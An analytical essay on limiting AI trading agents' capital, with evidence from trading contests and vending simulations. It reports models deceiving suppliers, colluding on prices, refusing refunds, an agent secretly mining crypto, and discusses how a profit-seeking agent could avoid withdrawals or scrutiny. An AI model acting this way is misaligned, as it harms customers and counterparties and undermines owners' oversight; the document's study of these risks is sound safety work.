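The owner of a trading account can keep it small by taking money out, whereas the Federal Reserve had to issue an order to stop Wells Fargo from growing. In an ordinary deployment of an AI agent, the principal, not the agent, owns the account and everything the agent earns in it. She can withdraw the profit, give the agent less to trade with, or end the arrangement, however large the account has become.

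Investors have long separated the right to trade from the right to take money out. A pension fund that hires an outside manager often keeps its securities at a custodian bank in its own name. The contract, called a mandate, lets the manager buy and sell but not take money out, and the pension fund can usually cancel it at short notice. Investors in a hedge fund have weaker rights because they own shares of a common pool. Many hedge funds allow withdrawals only once a quarter, with at least a month's notice. A principal who wants to control an agent's capital would therefore do better to keep the account in her own name.

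### Fixed allocations inside trading firms

Large hedge funds such as Millennium and Citadel divide their money among many teams of traders. Each team gets an allocation, usually stated as the size of the positions it may hold, including borrowed money. If a team with a $1 billion allocation makes $50 million, the profit goes to the firm, which pays the team part of it as a bonus. The allocation stays at $1 billion until the firm's managers change it.

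Losses affect the allocation much sooner. Under a commonly reported rule, the firm halves a team's allocation after a loss of about 5% and closes the team after a loss of 7.5% or 10%.

This kind of allocation is an absolute limit. Unlike the limits that venues and lenders set, it covers everything the team trades, so the team can't get around it by moving to another market. A firm could limit an AI agent the same way. The firm might still become very rich, as Jane Street has, but its owners would decide what to do with the money.

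### What a profit sweep does

In a profit sweep, the principal regularly withdraws whatever an account holds above a set amount. Suppose an agent starts with $10 million and earns 20% a year. The table compares the account with no withdrawals to the same account when the principal sweeps everything above $10 million at the end of each year.

| End of year | Balance if left alone | Balance after the sweep | Total paid to the principal |
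|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.0 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| 3 | $17.3 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 5 | $24.9 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| 10 | $61.9 million | $10 million | $20 million |

By holding equity down, the sweep also lets the principal turn a leverage limit proportional to equity into something close to an absolute limit. With a limit of 2:1, the account left alone could hold positions of about $124 million after ten years. The swept account starts each year with equity of $10 million or less, so its positions at that point can't exceed $20 million. If the agent then loses everything, the principal loses $10 million instead of $62 million.

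The threshold has to be a fixed sum, because withdrawing only a share of each year's profit slows growth without stopping it.

The principal can sweep only cash out of the account, so she may have to sell positions first. An agent that had learned to aim for a high balance might favor investments that are slow or expensive to sell, because these would discourage withdrawals. She could prevent this by limiting the agent to assets she can sell within a day or two.

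### Accounts for agents at retail brokers

Ordinary investors can now set up a simple version of this arrangement. In May 2026, the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its app and said more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents.

A Robinhood agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money in it. The customer can disconnect it at any time. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances and transactions in all of the customer's accounts but can trade only in its own. The early tools that Robinhood describes in *Trading with your agent* let an agent check prices and place or cancel orders, but not move money out of the account.

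Robinhood handles spending separately from trading. Customers can give an agent a virtual credit card with a limit that only the customer controls. An agent that turned $1,000 into $1 million by trading still couldn't spend more on the card than before.

At launch, agents could only buy shares and sell the ones they held, reportedly without margin. The Information reported that options followed soon afterwards. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who test the built-in agent before its release, allows for agent accounts with margin, so customers may get it too. The broker Public already offers margin to agents. According to its help page *Agents*, they use margin by default if the customer's account has it, but the customer can turn it off for each agent.

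A ban on margin would limit losses but would not stop growth, as the earlier example of an agent that never borrows shows. A separate account would not stop growth either. It limits how much of the customer's other money the agent can lose, but profits stay in the account, where the agent can trade with them. In its announcements, Robinhood describes separate funding, trade approvals and a way to disconnect the agent, but no automatic sweep of profits out of the account. A customer who wants profits moved out would have to withdraw them herself.

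Robinhood's built-in agents ask the customer to approve each trade unless she turns this setting off. The setting lets her veto trades, but if she approves every profitable one, her account grows just as fast as it would without the veto.

Limits on trade size can do more to hold the agent's capital down. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. Coinbase, a crypto exchange that also lets customers connect agents, reportedly lets them limit both an agent's capital and the size of its trades. Suppose an agent may trade no more than $1,000 at a time, makes an average of $5 on each trade and finds 20 such trades a day. It earns about $25,000 a year, whether the account holds $10,000 or $10 million. The account still grows, but its profits do not compound unless the agent finds more trades or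 the customer raises the limit. A limit on capital stops growth altogether if it applies to the whole balance, but not if it applies only to deposits.

The companies leave customers mostly responsible for using these controls. In its May disclosures, Robinhood warns that customers could lose their entire investment and says they "assume all risk" for their agents' orders. It also disclaims any duty to supervise or audit agents that customers connect, so customers must monitor them, although Robinhood acknowledges that an agent's strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. Under the employee agreement, pausing the agent prevents new orders but does not cancel those it has already submitted.

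Courts may not always accept this division of responsibility. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares an agent's suggestions and actions to what a customer might get from the internet or a friend, but that legal liability remains unclear. The disclosures mainly cover agents that make mistakes or lose money, and contain little to suggest that a customer whose agent steadily makes money should withdraw some of it.

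### Why owners leave the money in

The most obvious reason not to sweep an account is the cost. After ten years, the principal in the example has $30 million with the sweep and $62 million without it. If she invests each payment at 5% a year, she has about $35 million, so the sweep has cost her about $27 million. The cost rises with the agent's returns, reaching about $500 million if the agent earns 50% a year.

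The sweep costs the owner nothing if the strategy's capacity is only $10 million and any further money earns 5% whether she withdraws it or not. The owners of Renaissance's Medallion fund were in roughly this position, so we can't infer from their withdrawals what they would have done if the fund could have kept earning 40% or more on all its money. Owners are likely to be most willing to sweep when the size of the market would have limited the agent's trading anyway.

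Owners may also add money to a successful account. Shleifer and Vishny examined this in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), a paper about professional traders who bet that wrong prices will correct themselves. Their investors do not understand the strategies well enough to judge them directly, so they judge the traders by past returns. In the simplest version of the model, a trader who starts a period with funds F₁ and earns a return r has

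F₂ = F₁(1 + ar)

in the next period. The number a measures how strongly investors respond. If a is 1, they leave the profits in the fund and add nothing. If a is 2, they add another dollar for every dollar of profit, and after a loss they withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost.

Shleifer and Vishny consider only values of 1 or more, but smaller values describe an owner who withdraws profits. The table shows what happens to $10 million over ten years if the agent always earns 20%, however much it manages.

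| a | What the owner does with each dollar of profit | Balance after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Withdraws all of it | $10 million |
| 0.5 | Withdraws half | $26 million |
| 1 | Leaves it in | $62 million |
| 1.5 | Leaves it in and adds 50 cents | $138 million |
| 2 | Leaves it in and adds a dollar | $289 million |

The last two figures are probably too high, since returns tend to fall as a strategy gets larger. Still, an owner who rewards success can make an account grow much faster than its profits alone would.

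Shleifer and Vishny focused more on what happens after losses. If a wrong price gets worse before it corrects, traders who bet against it lose money and their investors withdraw funds, just when the opportunity is largest. An AI agent with a sound strategy could lose its funding this way after a bad year. Owners who judge an agent by its returns therefore restrain it when it loses money but give it more when it makes money, much as margin rules do.

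An owner may reasonably trust an agent more as its record gets longer, at least as a judge of markets. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs about four years of results before its average return is two standard errors above zero, a common test for whether it is more than luck. With a Sharpe ratio of 2, one year is enough. Parkiet's *Sztuczna inteligencja będzie zarządzać kontami tradingowymi u klientów Robinhooda* quotes a Robinhood vice president, Abhishek Fatehpuria, who expects few customers to give an agent much of their wealth on the first day but predicts larger allocations over several years. Robinhood would benefit if he is right, but investors have often increased their allocations to human managers in the same way.

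A record of profits shows that the agent can make money, but not what it would do with the money if it had the choice. An agent that wants a high balance for its own sake could produce the same record as one that wants to serve its owner. The record might therefore justify a larger allocation on financial grounds, but the owner can learn almost nothing from it about the risk that a sweep would guard against.

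Owners may also stop paying attention. Robinhood reports that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times for each customer with an agent account. Many of these uses are presumably price checks, but few customers will follow them all. An automatic sweep would need much less attention, because the owner would only have to set the threshold once and then resist raising it.

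The person who supervises the agent does not always own the money. A fund manager who charges clients 1% of assets a year earns $100,000 on a $10 million account and $620,000 on a $62 million account. If she trades their money with an AI agent, she has a reason to let the account grow even if her clients would be safer with a sweep.

### Agents that hold their own keys

A principal can sweep an account only if she can move the money in it. With cryptocurrency, an agent can hold money that no one else can move. Anyone who has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend the money in that wallet. If the principal keeps a copy of the key, she can still withdraw the money unless the agent moves it first, but if only the agent has the key, she can't withdraw anything without its cooperation.

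Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain why outsiders would find it hard to help her. Banks can freeze accounts and often reverse payments, but generally nobody can do either on a blockchain, the shared record of cryptocurrency transactions. Exchanges can still identify customers and block transfers, and companies that issue stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar) can freeze them. But Marino and Juels note that an agent could look for exchanges and stablecoins with weaker controls.

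The principal might still be able to turn off the computer the agent runs on. She would not get her money back, but the agent could not spend it either. Some developers are removing this option too, by running agents on decentralized networks of secure hardware.

An agent with its own key could still face leverage limits. Lending programs on blockchains usually require collateral worth more than the loan and sell the collateral automatically if its value falls too far. The argument about growth applies most directly to such an agent, because its limit would be proportional to its equity and it would have no owner to withdraw its profits.

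There is little sign so far that agents with wallets build lasting wealth. In Marino and Juels's best-known example, an agent often called Truth Terminal received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency and promoted the currency until the holding was worth more than $1 million. This wealth depended on publicity, so it resembles Archegos's paper gains more than Jane Street's profits. Other agents have lost money by mistake. One meant to give someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and an attacker tricked another into sending about $100,000. No bank could reverse these payments for their owners.

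An agent might also earn money that never passes through its principal's account. Marino and Juels describe how Alibaba researchers found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. Sweeping the agent's official account would not have recovered any money it earned that way.

### Companies run by AI

Some legal scholars want AI systems to control property openly. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI systems would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. An AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate, and no action would legally count as the company's without it. The manager could give other AI systems limited permission to act for the company.

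Arbel and colleagues give two main reasons for the proposal. The first is to connect what AI systems do with people who can answer for it. Every A-corp would need identifiable human owners, and the certificate would link its actions to them. A court could then hold the owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Their second reason is that they expect human liability to be insufficient. AI agents already make many decisions that no person reviews, and their aims may differ from those of their users. The law would therefore need to give the agents themselves a reason to behave well. Since resources help with almost any aim, an agent that controls an A-corp would want to protect the company's resources. If the company had to pay damages for harm, the agent would have less to pursue its aims with, so it would have a reason to avoid causing harm.

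This would work only if the law penalized the right agent. Arbel and colleagues argue that control over resources would also help with this. An AI manager would be careful to share power only with systems that had the same aims, because others might waste or steal the company's money. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of resources, while those that acted consistently and did well would survive. Courts could then treat each surviving A-corp as a single agent with reasonably stable aims.

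The proposal would control agents through their tendency to seek resources, but that tendency also makes a profitable misaligned agent worrying. Arbel and colleagues list "AI oligarchy and gradual disempowerment" among the objections they address.

Whether an A-corp's owners could take its profits would depend on whether they had powers over its AI manager like those shareholders have over directors. In an ordinary company, shareholders can't simply take money from the company's account, but they can usually replace the directors, who decide whether to pay a dividend. If an A-corp's owners could take everything at any time, the manager would have less reason to protect the company's money, which would weaken the incentive that Arbel and colleagues want to create.

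But that incentive does not require unlimited growth. An A-corp with $1 million loses no more from causing $10 million of harm than from causing $1 million, because it can't pay more than it has. This is a reason to let it keep $10 million if its work could cause that much harm, but not to let it keep $10 billion. Its owners could leave it a reserve large enough to cover likely damages and withdraw the rest. The AI manager would then gain less from doing well, but it could still lose the reserve by causing harm.

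## Can today's AI agents earn the steady profits the argument assumes?

The imaginary agents in earlier sections earned 20% or 50% every year. No general-purpose AI model has publicly done anything like this. Most of those that traded or ran a business with real money lost some of it. The few that profited did so over a few weeks, when luck can easily outweigh skill. Results in simulated businesses are better and improving, but the best-known simulation leaves little room for growth.

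Specialized software earns steady profits at firms such as Jane Street and Renaissance, where large staffs build it, feed it data and decide what to do with the gains. It is much less clear whether an AI model can do the same with little help.

### How long a record has to be

A strategy's Sharpe ratio is its average yearly return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. If the ratio is S and the standard deviation is σ, the average return above the interest rate is Sσ. After T years, luck gives the measured average a standard error of σ/√T, so the expected result is S√T standard errors above zero. Setting this equal to 2, the common test mentioned in the last section, gives

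T = (2/S)².

| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 3 | 5 months |
| 10 | 2 weeks |

Hardly any trader has a Sharpe ratio of 10. Jane Street's first losing month in about a decade implies a ratio of around 8, if its monthly results follow a bell curve. On that generous assumption, even Jane Street would need about three weeks to show that its profits weren't luck.

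The times in the table are also optimistic. An agent with a true ratio of 1 has only about an even chance of passing the test after four years, because its luck may be below average. It needs about eight years to have a four-in-five chance. Borrowing doesn't speed this up, since it multiplies the average return and the standard deviation by the same factor.

### Trading contests with real money

The startup Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which AI models trade real money without human help. The latest completed round began on November 20, 2025 and lasted two weeks. Eight models each received $10,000 in each of four parallel contests, $320,000 in total. They traded tokens that track the prices of American technology shares, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). One contest had no special conditions, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models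 their rivals' results, and one allowed maximum leverage.

Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models together lost about a third of the money and that only six of the 32 results were profitable. The winner, xAI's Grok 4.20, gained about 12% across the four contests and 35% in the one that showed rivals' results. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that Grok made money in all four. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28.

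The four contests covered the same shares over the same two weeks, so one correct view of the market could have produced a profit in all of them. Four profits out of four would be hard to put down to luck if the contests had been independent. Picking out the winner afterwards also makes it look more skilled than it may be. Among 32 independent traders with no skill, there is about an even chance that at least one will finish two standard errors above zero.

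An earlier round ran for 17 days in October and November 2025. Six models started with $10,000 each and traded crypto contracts with leverage of up to 20:1. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 gained 5%, while the other four lost between 31% and 63%. Sina notes that the results lack a comparison with bitcoin over the same days, so even Qwen's gain does not show that it beat the market.

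Leverage caps are well suited to agents like these, since at 20:1 a 5% price move in the wrong direction wipes out an account.

Heavy trading probably hurt returns too. In the contest that showed rivals' results, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each of Qwen's trades was worth half its starting money and cost 0.05% in fees and price gaps, the costs alone would have consumed about 35% of that money in two weeks. Heimer and Simsek found the same problem among human currency traders.

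Two weeks of gains or losses can be luck, so results from several contests are more informative. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Jim Moran, who writes the blog, told Business Standard that most of these experiments are still too short and noisy for firm conclusions.

Testing a model on past prices would give a longer record, but a 2026 model's training data already includes what happened to markets in 2020. Nof1 plans a longer next season that compares the models with simple strategies such as buying and holding. That season had not begun as of late November 2026, so both completed rounds tested models from 2025.

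Azhang says language models are good at research and at choosing tools, but bad at weighing the many things that move a share price. They mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often. His company plans to sell a system for building trading agents, so he has some financial interest in the view that a model needs such a system to have a chance of making a profit.

### Forecasting and betting

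AI models have become good forecasters, which makes their poor trading results more surprising. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In summer 2026, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

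Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Even a bot that matches the professionals has no edge if they have already set the price. Intelligent Alpha, a firm that runs a fund based on language models, reports that ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in late 2025. Those predictions, too, make money only if share prices don't already reflect them.

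Betting tests whether a forecast is good enough to beat the price, but the test also requires a long record. A $1 bet at even odds wins or loses $1, so its standard deviation is about $1. With an edge of 5%, a bettor needs (2/0.05)², or 1,600, separate bets before the expected profit is two standard errors above zero.

*KellyBench* (2026) has agents manage a betting bankroll through a full season of English Premier League football. The test season, 2023/24, has 380 matches over 120 match days, and an agent makes 500 to 1,000 tool calls to complete it. In one version, the agent can also consult more than 30 research papers on sports prediction and betting. An agent that made one even-odds bet on each match would need an edge of about 10% for its results to be distinguishable from luck. A model may also have memorized some of the results because the season is over, and the same objection applies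 to tests on old share prices.

### A year with one vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, is the best-known test of whether AI models can run a business. A model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine, and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week.

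Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the simulation ends early if the model fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the average year-end bank balance over five or six runs.

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The last column compares each model's balance with that estimate.

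| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |

Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had nearly doubled its score by September. Andon Labs gives margins of error of about $1,400 and $1,100 for these scores, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But newer models do not always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. Some models also raised their profits by deceiving suppliers and refusing refunds, which could lead to lawsuits in a real business.

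Andon Labs lists $11,182 as Opus 5's score for playing alone, but some news reports have misattributed the figure. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as Opus 5's average balance in a contest where it and two other models ran competing machines at the same location. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won that contest.

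Profits in the simulation have become more reliable as well as larger. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested an earlier version and found that every model had some runs that went off course. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. The best models now work at a consistent rate throughout the simulated year.

Petersson also intended the test to measure models' ability to acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. The current version measures only the first step. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much in a year. If it could multiply its whole balance by 31 every year, it would have about $15 million after three years. But it has only one machine, and customers would not buy 31 times as many drinks from it just because the balance had grown. At the same yearly profit, it would have about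 $45,500 after three years. Starting with $500,000 instead of $500 would hardly help, because it would have nothing to spend the extra money on.

### A simulated company with room to grow

Agents do worse in a test with more room for compounding. In *CEO-Bench*, which researchers at Princeton University released in 2026, an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. It starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients, and can reinvest its revenue. The researchers estimate that the best possible result is about $2.2 billion.

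Only three models finished with more than the original $1 million, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. A simple rule-based program with no AI beat nearly all the models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed above $1 million most consistently but did not reliably make a profit. Grok 4.20, which had won the Alpha Arena contest, did worst and went bankrupt in less than 40 days.

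The company is harder to run than the vending machine because costs come immediately and benefits come later. An agent that spends money on research may wait weeks to see any result, and it has to infer how satisfied its customers are from cancellations and complaints. Someone trying to turn trading profits into a large business would face the same difficulty. However, the test predates GPT-6 Astra, and given the progress on Vending-Bench, these scores may soon be out of date.

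### Businesses with real customers

Andon Labs has also let models start their own businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15, five each for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries, reports that each business started with $1,000 and that the test lasted 77 hours.

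The OpenAI businesses lost the least, $89 on average, without selling anything. The Anthropic businesses made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203. The worst performer, a service that printed funeral programs, made two sales and lost $503. All of the businesses would have done better by leaving the money in the bank. Still, few human founders make a profit in their first three days.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test from September. Seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing, although one billed strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had not done. Almost all chose to stay inactive for most of the time.

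The agents spent about $360 on purchases and other transactions, but running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 each. An agent with $300 would have to more than double its money in three days to pay for its own computing. An agent with $10 million could cover the same cost with a return of 0.004%. Computing costs would therefore become less of an obstacle as an agent grew, if it got through the early stage.

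Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is a longer experiment. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna hired two employees and chooses the products and prices. The shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, which alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

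However, the shop doesn't have to earn its rent. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* quotes an employee who said that Anthropic and Andon Labs would cover its rent and operations for three years, and that "we're not pushing sales". If the shop is still open in 2029, that won't show that it made a profit, because its backers will have been paying its costs.

Earlier trials of AI agents running real vending machines had mixed results. Anthropic reports that the machine in its San Francisco office lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked the agent into selling goods below cost. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes another machine, at the Wall Street Journal, that started with $1,000 and failed after the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

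The Anthropic machine later did much better. In June 2026, its co-creator Lukas Petersson said he doubted humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He has an interest in saying so, and his company's estimate for the simulated machine is four times what the best model has achieved. He also acknowledged that agents do worse as a business becomes more complicated. When about 25 journalists sent requests to one of his agents at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

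### Losing everything without a loan

An agent can also lose its capital without making a bad trade. On February 22, 2026, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it had, which it valued at about $250,000. Boston 25 News reports that an OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier and given it $50,000.

A leverage limit would not have prevented this, because it restricts the positions an account can hold, not the payments it makes.

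A restriction on payments would have helped. The early Robinhood agents could not have made this mistake because they had no tool for moving money out. The owner could have limited the size of each payment or required a person to approve large ones. These controls also protect against an agent that transfers money on purpose.

### Would a successful agent enter these contests?

Someone who had built a reliably profitable trading agent would have little reason to enter it in a public contest for $10,000. Publicity would attract imitators, who can destroy most of the profit, as in the earlier example of ten agents with the same edge. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, knows of no AI trading bot with a lasting edge. But he expects that when such strategies start to work, "you will not hear about it for a while".

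Agents in the contests also have fewer resources than they would at a trading firm. Moran expects the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster, cheaper trading. The public results are therefore a better guide to what ordinary customers can expect from an agent than to what the best-equipped firms can achieve with one.

On this evidence, the agents most people can use today need limits on their losses much more than limits on their growth. That would change if one of them gained a real edge, but its owner might not know for years. An agent that earns 20% a year above the interest rate, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, will have more than doubled its account by the time its record is long enough to rule out luck.

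## Would anyone notice a profitable agent with the wrong aims?

An owner will find it harder to learn what an agent wants than whether its profits are luck. Brokers, exchanges and regulators watch trading accounts closely, but they look for debts that a customer can't pay, positions that are too large and trades that break the rules. An agent that makes money lawfully gives them little reason to investigate, whatever it wants the money for.

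### What sets off a response

Profit by itself moves an account away from a margin call. A growing account can reach an exchange's position limit or accountability level, but only if the agent puts enough of the money into one market.

Exchanges and regulators also search trading records for signs of manipulation, such as spoofing (placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, so that others expect prices to move) and wash trading (trading with oneself to make a market look busy). American brokers must report transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury if they suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. Buying shares in the hope that they will rise has an obvious lawful purpose, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

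Complaints alert regulators to cases that automatic checks miss. Customers, rivals and former employees all complain, and the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. But these people need something to complain about. An investor who sold shares to the agent at the market price and then watched them rise may be annoyed, but the agent has done nothing wrong.

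Very good results can attract attention by themselves. In 2011, the SEC announced several cases from a program that screened hedge funds for returns that did not fit their stated strategies. Bernard Madoff's fraud had given the SEC good reason to do this, since his clients' statements showed steady gains for years from trades that never happened. Investigators use a screen like this to check whether the profits are real and whether the manager earned them as he claims. If an agent's profits pass both tests, investigators have no reason to ask what the agent intends to do with the money.

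### Jane Street's profits in India

Large profits did help bring Jane Street to the attention of India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). In April 2024, the firm sued the hedge fund Millennium and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking a secret strategy. Court proceedings revealed that the strategy traded Indian options and had earned about $1 billion in 2023. SEBI began examining Jane Street's trades after press reports about the lawsuit.

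On July 3, 2025, SEBI issued an interim order accusing Jane Street of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. According to Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October*, the firm allegedly bought shares and futures to support the index artificially while building large short positions in index options. It could afford to lose money on the shares if it made more on the options.

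SEBI put the unlawful gains at ₹4,843 crore (48.43 billion rupees), or about $567 million according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents* (2025). SEBI barred Jane Street from the market, then lifted the ban after the firm paid that sum into an escrow account. In September 2025, Jane Street was still choosing not to trade in India.

The alleged unlawful gains were a small part of Jane Street's profit in India. *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (The New Indian Express, 2026) gives SEBI's figures for January 2023 to March 2025. The firm gained ₹44,358 crore on index options and lost ₹7,687 crore on shares and futures, for a net profit of ₹36,671 crore, or about $4.3 billion at the same exchange rate. SEBI's order demanded about 13% of that. SEBI has since told the tribunal hearing Jane Street's appeal that its final order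 could be "much wider".

Jane Street denies manipulating the index and repeated its denial before the tribunal in October 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It has described the trades as ordinary arbitrage, which exploits a gap between the prices of the options and the shares. Its lawyers also cite two reviews from late 2024, one by India's National Stock Exchange and one by SEBI's own surveillance department. Both reportedly found no evidence that Jane Street had moved the index to benefit its options.

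Jane Street's lawyer, quoted in Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*, said SEBI opened a further inquiry after a hedge fund in the United Arab Emirates complained and met a senior SEBI official. The earlier reviews covered only 16 and 17 of the 27 months in SEBI's order, so they may have missed some of the trades at issue.

The appeal concerns access to evidence. Jane Street wants SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and trading records that identify who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says the other traders' identities are irrelevant because it does not accuse them of colluding with Jane Street. The tribunal reserved its decision on October 21, 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. SEBI told the tribunal it was still investigating.

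An AI agent could attract attention in the same way if it made billions in one country's markets, particularly if the traders who lost money could work out who had won it. Jane Street's profits gave people a reason to look, but the accusation rests on what the firm bought and sold and when, and even SEBI's departments reached different conclusions about that. An agent that earned the same amount across many markets, without a suspicious pattern in any of them, would be harder to notice and much harder to accuse of wrongdoing.

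### How the vending machine agents made their money

The vending machine tests in the last section show in more detail how agents earn their profits. In the Arena version, the competing models can send each other emails, goods and money. Each is told its rivals are AI systems, but not which models.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices with its rivals, then broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it recognized that fixing prices might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later proposed dividing up the products or setting minimum prices anyway.

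GPT-5.6 Sol won the contest even though it refunded its customers $655 across the six runs. Opus 5 refunded just $8.54. Its written reasoning in one run was that it could keep more money by not answering customers who wanted refunds, and that it would probably not be punished for this. That was correct in the simulation, where the models could report problems to management but always received the same automatic reply.

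The table compares the models' conduct with their final balances in two Arena contests. The July balances come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, and the September balances from Andon Labs.

| Contest | Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 | Broke 2 truces, paid $655 in refunds |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 | Invented quotes, broke 11 truces, paid $8.54 in refunds |
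| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 | Broke 1 truce |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| September 2026 | Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments |

None of the September models colluded, but all three deceived suppliers. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol paid about $109 in refunds per run, or 1.5% of its final balance, so treating customers better cost it very little.

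Other comparisons of conduct and profit are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models but also performed worse. Claude Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8 and still earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it finished behind both. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, said the model had beaten Opus 4.7 with clean tactics.

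In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence that Fable 5 colludes more is suggestive but not strong.

Nobody could have ranked these models by honesty from their balances. Andon Labs found the misconduct by reading the models' emails and written reasoning. Fable 5, for example, ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as an attempt to stabilize the market.

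Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to persuade it. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, rather than on how much harm it would do. If that is right, people who rely on complaints and obvious violations will miss much of what such a model does. But training may instead have taught it more firmly that fraud is wrong. Fable 5 also knew that its customers were simulated, and it might treat real ones differently.

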